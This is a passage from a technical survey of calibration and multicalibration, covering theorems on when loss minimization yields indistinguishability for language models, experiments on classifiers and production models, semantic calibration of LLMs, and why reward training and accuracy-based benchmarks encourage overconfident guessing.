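3. If the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k), keep the smaller model. Otherwise move up one step and compare again.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the threshold is 0.01/40, or 2.5 × 10^−4 per token. A model that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln V. By the counting argument used for exceptional sizes, the loss can therefore fall by more than the threshold in at most 4k·ln V/ε² steps. This bound is a tenth of the range, so two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

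With two tokens, the starting step lies between about 2,770 and 30,500, and the two consecutive sizes differ by less than a tenth of a percent. Developers usually train a few widely spaced sizes, such as the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3. The improvement from one version to the next may be large even if every small step between them would pass the test.

### The costs of the guarantee

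For a fixed vocabulary, the final model's size is on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, and no distinguisher with at most ℓ nodes and running time τ has an advantage above ε. The size doesn't depend on document length, but halving ε makes the bound 16 times larger, and the constants are large. For ℓ = 1,000, k = 10, ε = 0.1 and two tokens, the starting model may have between 130 billion and 16 trillion nodes.

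Again with two tokens, the running time is τ multiplied by (k·2^k) to a power of order k/ε². In the same example, the smallest starting step allows about 81,920^2773 updates per token for each update of the distinguisher, a number with more than 13,600 digits. The best model might not use all this time, but the proof requires a limit this high because otherwise the corrected model could fall outside the class. So the theorem shows that a model of bounded size can pass these tests and that exact minimization would find one, but no computer could run the search or, in general, the resulting model.

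A second theorem in the paper limits the precision of the numbers in the network, so that a few nodes can't encode an enormous computation in very long numbers. The number of bits per node is polynomial in k and 1/ε, but with the stated constants it comes to billions in this example. Practical networks use 32 or fewer.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum at each size. Its argument can tolerate a gap, although the paper doesn't state this version. If the larger of the two models ends δ above its lowest achievable loss, every distinguisher's advantage is at most

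√(4k · (observed fall in loss + δ)).

With k = 10 and an observed fall in loss of 2.5 × 10^−4, the bound is 0.22 for δ = 0.001 and 0.64 for δ = 0.01. It reaches 1 at about δ = 0.025, where it rules nothing out. A developer who sees no improvement from a larger model therefore can't tell whether the smaller model is indistinguishable from the data or both training runs stopped early.

### Errors at rare positions

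The advantage is an average over all positions, so mistakes at a small share of them barely affect it. Suppose answers to arithmetic problems start at 1 percent of positions. A distinguisher that checks only these answers has an advantage of at most 0.01, even if the model gets every one wrong. The theorem with ε = 0.1 therefore doesn't rule out a model that gets all of them wrong.

As with small groups in the network theorem, the proof supports a stronger bound than the paper states. Let μ be the share of positions at which d flags the model's continuation. Multiplying the probability of flagged blocks by e^(−a/μ) instead of e^(−a), and choosing the group of windows with the largest total gain, lowers the loss by at least

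a²/(2kμ) per token.

The network stays the same size, since only a constant changes. If real text is never wrong, then a = μ and the reduction is μ/(2k). With k = 10 and the threshold of 2.5 × 10^−4, μ can be at most 0.005, so the model gets at most half of the arithmetic answers wrong. To guarantee that it gets at most 1 percent of them wrong, the threshold would have to be 50 times lower.

### The factoring example

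Cao and Vempala give an example to explain why a long running time may be unavoidable. Suppose each document states a whole number and then its prime factors, as in "8633 = 89 × 97". A program that can work in any order can easily produce such documents by choosing the primes first, multiplying them, and writing the product in front. The documents are also easy to check by multiplying the factors and testing whether each is prime. But a language model has to write the factors after seeing only the product, and no known efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes.

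The theorem still applies because its networks have time to try every continuation. If the product has 2,048 bits, a common length in cryptography, its two factors have about 620 decimal digits in total, so there are about 10^620 continuations.

The argument for stopping fails when models have a realistic limit on running time. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, models of two consecutive sizes will both be unable to do it, and their losses will be nearly the same. The procedure would then accept a model whose answers a checker could reject almost every time. A correction that would lower the loss exists, but a model with limited time can't compute it, just as logistic regression couldn't express the correction it needed.

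The difficulty arises only when the window is long enough to contain a whole answer. To check the first digit of a factor without the remaining digits, a next-token distinguisher would have to factor the number. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues could therefore give an efficient algorithm for next-token distinguishers without contradicting the belief that factoring is hard.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) relates the loss that efficient next-token models can't avoid to next-bit pseudoentropy, which measures how random each bit looks to any efficient test that is given the bits before it. Roughly, an efficient model can get within a given distance of the lowest possible loss exactly when the pseudoentropy exceeds the true entropy by no more than that distance. In the factoring example, the product determines the factors, so they add no entropy. But if factoring is hard, they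 must add pseudoentropy, because an efficient model with almost no loss on them could factor the product.

The order of generation also affects how hard this text is to generate. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) connects a similar notion of pseudoentropy to efficient samplers that build a string by insertions. A sampler that could write the factors first and then insert the product before them could generate this text easily.

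### Comparison with the theorem for binary labels

The proofs of the two theorems have the same structure, but the theorems differ in the checker's input and in the resources the correction requires.

| | Błasiok and colleagues | Cao and Vempala |
|---|---|---|
| The checker sees | The input x and the prediction f(x) | A real prefix and the next k tokens, but not the model's probabilities |
| The theorem bounds | The correlation between the auditor and y − f(x) | The difference between how often the distinguisher flags model text and real text |
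| Nodes added per correction | The auditor's size plus 2 | The distinguisher's size, copies of the hidden nodes, and about 7k more |
| Effect on running time | Adds the auditor's own computation | Multiplies it by at least k(V^k + 1) |
| Minimization | To within a stated gap | Exact |

Because the distinguisher can't see the model's probabilities, the guarantee is closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration. With k = 1 and only the tokens 0 and 1, the advantage equals

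E[(d(s, 1) − d(s, 0)) · (q(1 | s) − y)],

which, apart from its sign, is the correlation between the error and an auditor that depends on the prefix alone. A model that satisfies the theorem could still be wrong in a consistent way whenever it gives a probability of 0.9, as long as no distinguisher of size ℓ can work out from the prefix when that will happen. The lemma about the KL divergence has no such restriction, since the model's probabilities are themselves a function of the prefix. The restriction comes from the bound on the network's size, which treats the distinguisher as a separate RNN that reads only text.

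In both theorems, the model also has to be larger than its checkers. In cryptography, a small pseudorandom generator can fool much larger tests. But Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, proved a lower bound on the size of multiaccurate predictors, which shows that a small predictor can't, in general, fool every distinguisher of polynomial size.

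### Transformers and gradient descent

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a version of the theorem for transformers, the architecture of most current language models, or for gradient descent. A transformer performs a limited amount of computation before each token, so it can't go through every k-token continuation as the RNN does. Cao and Vempala suggest that for some kinds of text a model could compute the sum over continuations without listing them all, for example by dynamic programming, which reuses the results of shared subproblems. They also leave open how much training data the procedure needs. The earlier results on parities also apply to gradient descent in this setting. If each document consists of 50 random bits followed by their parity, training may never find the small network that predicts the last token.

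An extension looks much easier for next-token distinguishers. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues note that if a model ends in a softmax, which converts a score for each token into probabilities, the correction only subtracts a multiple of the distinguisher's output from those scores. Any architecture that can run the distinguisher alongside the model can do this without searching over continuations.

Combining this with the counting argument of Błasiok and colleagues gives a result that neither paper states. Suppose that adding a distinguisher with ℓ nodes, which scores all V tokens in the vocabulary at once, enlarges the model by about ℓ nodes. Then, at all but about 2ℓ·ln V/ε² sizes, every such distinguisher has an advantage of at most √(ε² + 2δ) against a model within δ of its lowest achievable loss. For ℓ = 1,000, V = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, there are at most about 2.2 million exceptional sizes,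 or 0.2 percent of the sizes up to a billion nodes. Letting the distinguisher also take the model's probabilities as an input would restore the link to multicalibration. But it would test only one token of text at a time, and the result would still assume that training ends close to the minimum.

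## Experiments on the multicalibration of trained classifiers

A developer usually can't verify the theorems' assumptions for her own network, but she can measure its errors. She chooses groups and compares the network's predictions with the outcomes in each one, using data the network wasn't trained on. The result depends a lot on how she weighs errors in groups of different sizes.

### Measuring the error

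Suppose a network's predictions are 0.1 too high for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. The definition behind the network theorem averages over everyone, so this error counts as only 0.001. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, would count it as 0.1, because they calculated the calibration error within each group and reported the largest. They did this with the expected calibration error, using ten bins, and with smooth ECE, a version that blends neighbouring predictions instead of sorting them into bins. (Smooth ECE is not the same as the smooth calibration error defined earlier.)

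The largest error over many groups tends to come from a small group, where chance has the most influence. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that allows for this. For a group with n members, let D be the largest value of

|sum of y − f(x) over the members whose predictions lie in some range| / n

over all ranges of predictions. This is what an auditor would find if it were 1 on the members in that range and 0 elsewhere. No bins are necessary, because the search covers every range. They then divide D by

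σ = √(sum of f(x)(1 − f(x))) / n,

the standard deviation of the group's average outcome if the predictions are right. For a correct predictor, D/σ is on average at most about 1.6 in any one group, whatever its size. The final measure is the largest D/σ over all groups, multiplied by the σ of the whole population to bring it back to a scale from 0 to 1. When Guy and colleagues left out the division by σ, the measure became noisy.

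If predictions are spread similarly in every group, this measure weights a group's error by the square root of the group's share of the population, so the error in the example counts as 0.01. The refined bound derived earlier from the network theorem has the same weighting, since it limits √μ·|b|, where μ is the group's share and b is its average error.

Guy and colleagues also generate groups automatically, so a developer has to name only the features she cares about. They start with everyone, pick a feature at random, split the group at the median of that feature's distinct values, and continue with one side chosen at random. They repeat this until the group is close to a minimum size, typically about ten people, and save every group along the way.

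### Small networks on tabular data

Hansen and colleagues wanted to know how often ordinary training already yields multicalibration and when developers need to correct a model afterward. They used five tabular datasets, each with roughly ten to twenty overlapping groups. The groups were based on features such as race, sex, age and education, or on pairs of features, as in "Black women". Each group made up at least 0.5 percent of its dataset. The neural networks had one to three hidden layers and at most 512 hidden nodes. For comparison, they also trained decision trees, random forests, logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes.

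Hansen and colleagues then tried to improve each model with two kinds of multicalibration algorithm. HKRR, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, repeatedly corrects the model's predictions, one group and one range of predictions at a time. HJZ, a 2023 family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, treats finding and correcting errors as a two-player game. They also tested ordinary recalibration methods that ignore the groups, such as isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing step function to the predictions. They held out between 1 and 100 percent of the training data for the correction and kept the settings with the lowest worst-group error on validation data. In total, they ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 tabular models.

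The table gives the smooth ECE of the neural networks on test data.

| Dataset and outcome | Cases | Everyone | Worst group | Worst group after HKRR | After HJZ | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income: earns over $50,000 | 195,665 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| HMDA: mortgage application accepted | 114,185 | 0.049 | 0.092 | 0.076 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Bank Marketing: client subscribes to a deposit | 45,211 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
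| Credit Default: client defaults | 30,000 | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| MEPS: at least ten medical visits | 11,079 | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The best correction lowered the worst-group error by at most about 0.01, except on the mortgage data. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models that are already calibrated overall tend to be multicalibrated too. The mortgage data fit this pattern, since the network there was also the worst calibrated overall. A second set of groups led to much the same conclusions.

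Multicalibration algorithms helped much more with models that were poorly calibrated to begin with. On the medical data, naive Bayes had a worst-group error of 0.287, which HKRR reduced to 0.104 and isotonic regression to 0.122. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent within each class and doesn't minimize a proper loss for predicting the label. The support vector machines were also poorly calibrated, but Hansen and colleagues had treated their yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0.

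Correction could also reduce accuracy, especially when it used 40 to 80 percent of the training data. For networks on the mortgage data, the setting with the lowest worst-group error was about 2 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate one. Some of the HKRR results in the table involved much larger losses. On ACS Income, HKRR lowered the network's accuracy from 81 to 62 percent, and its results were the same to three decimal places when it started from naive Bayes or a support vector machine. The selected setting was probably the one that held out all the training data, in which case the starting model predicts 1/2 for everyone. Choosing a model by its worst-group error alone can therefore favour one whose predictions barely distinguish between people.

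Holding out less data would avoid part of this problem, so Hansen and colleagues also tried correcting models on the same data they were trained on. In one case on the mortgage data, this lowered the worst-group error by 0.025 compared with holding data out. On Credit Default, it often raised the error by 0.05 to 0.1. A network that fits its training data closely makes few errors on that data, so the algorithm has little to correct, even if the network makes many errors on new data.

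### How much the tabular results support the theorem

Some of the remaining error in the table may be chance. The smallest group in Credit Default consists of 225 married people over 60, so a test set with a fifth of the data contains about 45 of them. About 27 percent of the group defaulted. Even if each had the same risk and the network predicted it exactly, the default rate in the test set would typically differ from the prediction by 0.066, which is more than the worst-group error of 0.061 in the table. Hansen and colleagues report standard deviations over five random splits of the training and validation data, but the test set stayed the same, so the standard deviations leave out this noise.

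Good results in these groups are also weak evidence for the network theorem, because the theorem covers every auditor with k nodes and twenty groups are a tiny part of that class. The networks were also small. If ten nodes are enough to pick out a group and a range of predictions, the counting argument allows up to 300 exceptional sizes at a tolerance of 0.1 and up to 30,000 at 0.01. A network with 512 hidden nodes could therefore easily have an exceptional size at a tolerance of 0.01. At 0.1, the theorem as stated doesn't constrain the average error in a group that makes up less than 10 percent of the population.

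Part of the result has a simpler explanation than the theorem. Logistic regression, to which the theorem doesn't apply, did about as well as the networks, with worst-group errors between 0.053 and 0.101. With a weak penalty on its weights, logistic regression is nearly multiaccurate for its own features on the training data, and many of the chosen groups were such features or close to them. Auditors that a developer would not have thought of, such as complicated combinations of occupation, age and predicted income, would be a harder test.

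Hansen and colleagues chose the training settings by validation accuracy instead of validation loss. Two networks can have the same accuracy and very different losses, since accuracy depends only on whether each prediction is above or below 1/2. The experiments therefore tested networks that developers might use, but not necessarily those with the lowest loss.

### Larger networks on images and text

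Plain training did less well on more complex data. Hansen and colleagues trained six networks on two image and two text datasets with roughly 200,000 to 450,000 examples each. The largest network had around 90 million parameters, very small by 2026 standards. HKRR reduced the worst-group error in five of the six cases. For a vision transformer trained to detect tumours in lymph node images, it cut the worst group's smooth ECE from 0.07 to 0.02.

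| Network and task | Everyone | Worst group | Worst group after HKRR | After HJZ | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT: whether a comment is toxic | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56: whether a product review is positive | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, remained 91.5 percent accurate after HKRR, while the ResNet's accuracy fell from 86.7 to 84.8 percent.

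Isotonic regression adjusts each prediction based only on its value, so it can remove only errors that depend on that value. For DistilBERT, it removed nearly half of the worst-group error and did better than either multicalibration algorithm, so much of the problem was ordinary miscalibration. For the ResNet, it reduced the overall calibration error from 0.039 to 0.007, but the worst-group error remained at 0.078, which means most of that error was specific to certain groups.

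These groups were easy to recognize. For the product reviews, Hansen and colleagues defined each group by a word in the text, such as "garbage" or "incredible", and an auditor needs very few nodes to detect a word. They grouped the medical images by the hospital and the slide they came from. The theorem covers such groups only if a small network can recognize them from the image.

The failures have several possible causes, which the experiments don't separate. Hansen and colleagues suggest that parts of the larger networks may not represent the relevant groups well enough. The networks may also have overfit, since all six went through their training data between 5 and 50 times, whereas the theorem is most relevant to training in a single pass. Or training may have stopped well above the lowest loss the network could reach, or a slightly larger network may have been able to reach a lower one.

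An experiment could fit the same kind of correction once to the training data and once to fresh data. If only the correction fitted to fresh data helps on a test set, the network has probably overfit. If both help, the network could be enlarged by about the size of the correction and retrained from several starting points. A lower loss would then suggest that the original network was too small, but the loss might not fall even if it was, because training could miss the improvement.

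A classifier can make an error of this size on a small group and still have a nearly optimal loss, as the refined bound allows. If its predictions for 1 percent of the population are all 0.07 too high, correcting them lowers the squared loss by only about 0.00005.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repetition of these experiments with newer networks trained in the ordinary way. Later work has mostly studied smaller groups or better corrections.

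### Very small groups

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, extended the tabular experiments to many more groups. They predicted employment and income from census data for the ten most populous US states in each of four years, which gave 80 tasks. The groups were racial groups, disabled people, and disabled members of each racial group, with up to 81 groups in a single task. Up to 55 of the groups each contained at most 0.25 percent of the population. The network had three hidden layers of 200 nodes and was trained to minimize cross-entropy.

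For employment, the average worst-group error was 0.674. This measure is the largest average error in any of about ten prediction ranges within any group. But the smallest group had only about 29 members on average before Halevy and colleagues split the data for training and testing. If one person is alone in her range, has a prediction of 0.67 and has no job, the error is 0.67. A predictor that gave each person's true probability would also do badly on this measure. When disabled people were the only group, the error on the income task was 0.109.

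The comparisons between training methods are more informative because they all use the same measure. Mixup, which replaces pairs of training examples with weighted averages of their inputs and labels, lowered the worst-group error for employment from 0.674 to 0.628. Correcting the network on held-out data with an adapted version of HKRR gave an error of 0.559, and combining the two methods gave 0.526. The combination reduced balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two labels, from 82.4 to 81.6 percent.

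Methods designed for fairness often increased the error. Balancing each training batch between a group and everyone else raised it to 0.705, and adding a fairness penalty on averaged examples raised it further, to 0.715 in one version. A penalty for differences in average predictions between groups can conflict with calibration, because the groups may have different true rates. Correction didn't always reduce the error either. It raised the error from 0.109 to 0.147 on the income task with disabled people as the only group.

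For each plainly trained network, Halevy and colleagues kept the version with the best balanced accuracy on validation data. As in the experiments of Hansen and colleagues, that version may not have the lowest loss.

### Corrections to production models

A practical correction method has to work without a list of groups and without making predictions worse. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. MCGrad takes an existing model and a set of features, and proceeds as follows:

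1. Fit a collection of small decision trees that take the features and the current prediction as inputs and adjust the logit to lower the log loss.
2. Multiply the new logit by a constant, usually close to 1, that lowers the loss further.
3. Repeat with the new prediction as input, and stop when the log loss on validation data no longer falls.

Each leaf of a tree picks out a group and possibly a range of predictions, so the trees audit the model using both x and f(x). If the first round doesn't lower the validation loss, MCGrad leaves the model unchanged. The method thus directly checks whether a simple correction could still reduce the loss, whereas the network theorem has to assume that none could.

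Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 tabular datasets, with logistic regression as the starting model and a large collection of automatically generated groups. Following Guy and colleagues, they measured the largest D/σ over the groups. This averaged 29 for logistic regression, far above the value of about 1.6 expected in a single group when the predictions are right. But the value depends on the amount of data, because σ shrinks as the number of cases grows. For 100,000 cases with predictions near 1/2, a value of 29 corresponds to an error of only about 0.046 on the scale from 0 to 1.

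MCGrad reduced the measure by 56 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for isotonic regression and 1 percent for HKRR. On the groups that Hansen and colleagues had chosen by hand, MCGrad reduced it by 54 percent, isotonic regression by 16 percent and HKRR by 36 percent.

Tax and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier finding that isotonic regression is often competitive with multicalibration algorithms. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. On the generated groups, MCGrad reduced the measure by only 3 percent on the 11,079 cases in MEPS and 4 percent on the 30,000 in Credit Default, but by 93 percent on a census dataset with 3.2 million cases. Hansen and colleagues may have had too little data in the small tabular datasets to detect or correct many of the errors. But the starting model in Tax and colleagues' benchmark was logistic regression, so the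 results don't show how a neural network would have done.

Meta's production models offer a broader but less direct test. On one platform, 27 models, all collections of decision trees, already had Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to a model's scores. In live experiments, MCGrad had a statistically significant advantage over Platt scaling on 24 of them. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad, and later another 65.

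| | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models with lower log loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in log loss | −1.39% | −0.86% |
| Share with lower expected calibration error | 86% | 86% |
| Median change in expected calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Share with better precision–recall area | 76.7% | 75.4% |

Tax and colleagues don't report multicalibration error for the production models, so these results don't show how large the violations were or how far MCGrad reduced them. But the area under the precision–recall curve depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so a correction that rescales the predictions without changing their order can't improve it. The improvement therefore suggests that many models had errors that varied with the features, although the median improvement was only 0.32 percent in the first period and 0.06 percent in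 the second.

The fall in log loss also limits how large the typical violation could have been. For a model with a log loss of 0.3, for example, a 1.39 percent reduction is about 0.004. As in the cross-entropy version of the network theorem, if an auditor has correlation β, the loss can be reduced by at least 2β². If no correction in the class could have done better than MCGrad, the largest correlation was therefore at most about 0.046. That bound would still allow a very large error in a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

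These models show that a model trained on log loss can be good enough to deploy and still be improved by a simple correction. They provide less evidence about large neural networks. Some of the worst results also came from mistakes in the data, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations, and no theorem about minimizing the training loss covers that case.

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses when methods like MCGrad are guaranteed to work. If the corrections can include every function u + η·b(x), where u is the current prediction, b is an auditor that sees only x, and η is any step size, then a model that no correction can noticeably improve is multiaccurate. To guarantee multicalibration, the method must also be able to apply a correction only to predictions in a chosen interval, and it must round the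 final predictions to a limited number of values. Without rounding, tiny differences between predictions can make the expected calibration error large, as in the earlier two-case example.

The reasoning is the same as in the network theorem, except that the developer chooses the class of corrections and can search it on fresh data. If the search finds no correction that helps, she knows which auditors her model has passed, within the limits of the search and the sample.

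## Calibration observed in pretrained and post-trained language models

Nobody can run the training procedure in Cao and Vempala's theorem, so researchers have to measure whether real language models are calibrated. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because the answer is a single token and researchers can compare the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D with how often each is right. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) found that base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, were well calibrated on such questions.

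Most answers are longer than one token. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token's probability gives its confidence in the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by a team at Apple, measured calibration for the meaning of an answer instead.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

For each question, the researchers gave the model five solved examples and sampled 50 answers from its own token probabilities. They then grouped the answers by meaning, comparing the final numbers or formulas for maths problems and using a second language model to identify matching answers for other questions.

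The model's confidence is the share of the 50 answers that fall in the largest group. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 Rome and 5 Berlin, the confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 0.7, the largest group's answer is correct 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other confidence value.

This definition ignores the smaller groups. Suppose a model always gives 70 percent to one answer and 30 percent to another. The model meets the definition if the first answer is right 70 percent of the time, even if the second is never right. Requiring the right probability for every group would rule this out, but with many possible answers, even estimating the error would take too much computation.

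Measuring confidence from 50 samples also overstates it when it is low. If a model picked a birthday at random from 365 dates, the most common date among 50 answers would typically appear twice, so the measured confidence would be 0.04 instead of 0.003.

### When next-token training should produce it

The theory extends the link between calibration and post-processing to many classes. With K possible answers, the prediction f(x), the label y and the logits are all lists of K numbers. An auditor w also returns K numbers, as a vector of length at most 1, and its correlation with the error is the average of the sum of w·(y − f(x)) over the classes. Let CE be the largest such correlation, and let the gap be the largest reduction in loss from adding a multiple of some w to the logits. If the predicted probabilities change at a rate of at most λ as the logits change, and the multiples are at most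 1/λ in size, then

CE²/2 ≤ λ · gap ≤ CE.

The proof is the same as for two classes. With a single logit, λ is 1/4, which gives the earlier bounds of 2·CE² and 4·CE.

For semantic calibration, the relevant correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by e^s, where s depends only on the confidence v, and then rescales. The Apple team prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its expected log loss. A short calculation shows why. Let y be 1 if the reference answer belongs to the largest group and 0 otherwise. The correction changes the loss by

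ln(1 − v + v·e^s) − s·y,

which is also the change in the cross-entropy of an ordinary yes-or-no prediction v when its logit moves by s. If a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question but is right on only 60 percent, the best correction multiplies the largest group by 0.64 and lowers the loss by about 0.023 per answer.

A language model has to make this correction one token at a time. It would multiply each possible next token's probability by

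1 + (e^s − 1)·g,

where g is the probability, once that token is in place, that the finished answer will fall in the largest group. In the example, "Paris" as a first token has g = 1, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64 before rescaling. "Rome" has g = 0 and keeps its weight. "The" might lead to Paris 70 percent of the time, and its factor is then 0.75. A network that can already compute g needs only a small extra circuit. In Cao and Vempala's construction, the network had to try every continuation to get comparable information.

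By this argument, a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model doesn't have to predict which answer is correct. The equivalence and the small circuit have proofs. The remaining step assumes that training finds every correction that is easy to learn, and the network theorem of Błasiok and colleagues only partly supports that assumption.

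The assumption also has to hold for the kind of question in the test. If trivia questions made up one in 100,000 training documents, fixing the error in the example would lower the average loss per document by only about 0.0000002. The team consider the assumption plausible for question types that make up a reasonable share of the training text. They do not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

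### Base models that answer directly

The team ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four sets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (questions that were hard for earlier OpenAI models). They asked the models for a short answer, a full sentence or, in maths, step-by-step reasoning.

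Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. The table gives the smooth ECE for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2. "Tuned" models were further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short answer | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
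| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

Errors that change sign over confidence ranges shorter than about 0.05 partly cancel in this measure.

Among base models that answered directly, calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with size. The new result fits the argument, because a weak model may predict its own answers as easily as a strong one. It can be calibrated by spreading its answers widely when it is usually wrong.

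The team explain why image classifiers are less consistently calibrated in much the same way as Błasiok and colleagues do. The team add that classifier developers often watch accuracy and keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise, whereas language model developers stop before that.

### Answers after step-by-step reasoning

When the same Qwen3 base models reasoned before answering, their calibration error rose to between 0.20 and 0.23. Base models that reason tend to be underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. For example, if the most common answer made up 70 percent of the samples and was right every time, the calibration error would be 0.3.

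We would expect this from the argument. A model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer before the first token, so it can't compute g and make the correction. But a checker that has sampled 50 finished answers could easily make it by treating a confidence of 0.7 as near certainty.

The team tested this explanation on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, to produce each model's final answer straight from the question, and measured the KL divergence between the adapter's answers and the model's own. The calibration error was small where the divergence was small. The large values came from the reasoning runs and from the smallest model answering in sentences. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and most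 of the contrast was between reasoning and direct answers, so it can't separate the effect of predictability from other effects of long answers.

### Training on a reward

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on human preferences or on whether its answers are correct. The argument that minimizing a proper loss produces calibration still applies to questions like those in the training examples if developers minimize cross-entropy on example answers, but not if they maximize a reward.

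Suppose a question has two candidate answers with a 70 and a 30 percent chance of being right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A calibrated model that gives the answers in those proportions earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average, while a model that always gives the first earns 0.7. Because the expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, the best policy assigns probability 1 to the most likely answer, just as minimizing absolute error turned a 60 percent chance into a certainty. On questions like this one, the model's confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0.7.

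Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this need not prevent miscalibration. With a penalty of 0.1 times the KL divergence from the calibrated model, the best policy still gives the first answer 99 percent of the time. Reward training therefore removes the reason to expect calibration, but this does not prove that a reward-trained model must be miscalibrated, since training may stop early or use a different reward.

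Many of the tuned models in the Apple experiments were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. When they reasoned, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The calibration errors above 0.94 in the table need a separate explanation, because a model can reach them only by repeating one answer almost every time and being wrong on almost every question. Some of these errors may come from the answer format, since Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word, and the team discarded those responses.

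A comparison of three models built on Mistral-7B better isolates the effect of the training method. The base model and a version trained on example answers with cross-entropy were both better calibrated than a third version, which had the same cross-entropy training followed by direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show a similar contrast before and after reinforcement learning.

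They add that common tests also reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90 percent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develop the case against accuracy-based scoring further. Even a model that responded perfectly to confidence thresholds need not be semantically calibrated, because above the threshold its best policy is still to give the most likely answer every time.

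### The rescaling argument about hallucination

Calibration can itself lead a language model to make false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that cannot be inferred from patterns in the data. The 2025 paper generalizes the result and explains why pretraining should produce the calibration that the result assumes.

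Assume the training documents contain no errors. Let V be the set of valid documents and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. Let A be the set of documents whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|. The calibration error δ is the absolute difference between the share of documents the model generates that are in A and the share of real documents that are in A. A checker can estimate δ from samples of both. Unlike Cao and Vempala's distinguishers, this test uses the model's own probabilities.

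Now multiply the probability of every document in A by s and rescale. If a share a of real documents and a share b of the model's documents lie in A, the expected log loss changes by

ln(1 − b + s·b) − a·ln s.

The derivative at s = 1 is b − a, whose absolute value is δ. So if δ isn't zero, some rescaling lowers the loss. If the model class can express that rescaling, the model is not at a local minimum. For a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the best choice is s = 4/9, which lowers the loss by 0.044 per document.

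To connect this to errors, suppose someone draws either a real document or a random member of E, with equal chances, and judges it valid if it lies in A. Let m be the rate of wrong judgements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of the model's documents that contain errors satisfies

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The quantity 2m is the share of real documents outside A plus the fraction of E inside A. Each erroneous document inside A has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the second part is at most the probability that the model generates an error inside A. The first part is within δ of the probability that the model generates a document outside A. Such a document is either an error or valid, and the valid documents outside A have a total model probability of at most |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts shows that 2m is at most the probability that the model generates an error, plus |V|/|E|,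 plus δ.

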